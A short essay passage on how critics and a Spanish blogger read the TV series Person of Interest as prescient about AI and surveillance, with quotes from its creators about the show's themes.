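Recent admirers of *Person of Interest* tend to praise its foresight about AI. Semafor said in a 2025 headline that the series had predicted AI. In *Person of Interest (Vigilados), una gran serie sobre la vigilancia sin límites*, a post on the Spanish blog Microsiervos, Wicho (2026) calls it even more relevant now than when it began. Wicho, who watched all of it on Netflix in the summer of 2026, connects it with the power of algorithms, whether an AI's goals match its users' needs, and the use of AI to choose targets in war.

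Plageman had expected the emphasis to change. He told Maass that after Snowden, people no longer asked whether the surveillance in the series was science fiction, so the writers needed a new subject. He compared the race to build AI to the Manhattan Project, but with Silicon Valley billionaires competing as well as governments.

Wicho describes how government agents deal with the Machine's targets, usually with two or three shots, and asks sarcastically what happened to the right to a fair trial. But Wicho is much more relaxed about Finch's habit of getting into databases and hacking electronic locks, calling it "geekerío", or geeky stuff. One blogger can't represent a whole audience, but the critics would predict this reaction: alarm at the government's spying and affection for the heroes' spying. Nolan had acknowledged in 2013 that the series assumes such a device could do good "in the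 right hands", and he expected that idea to be controversial.
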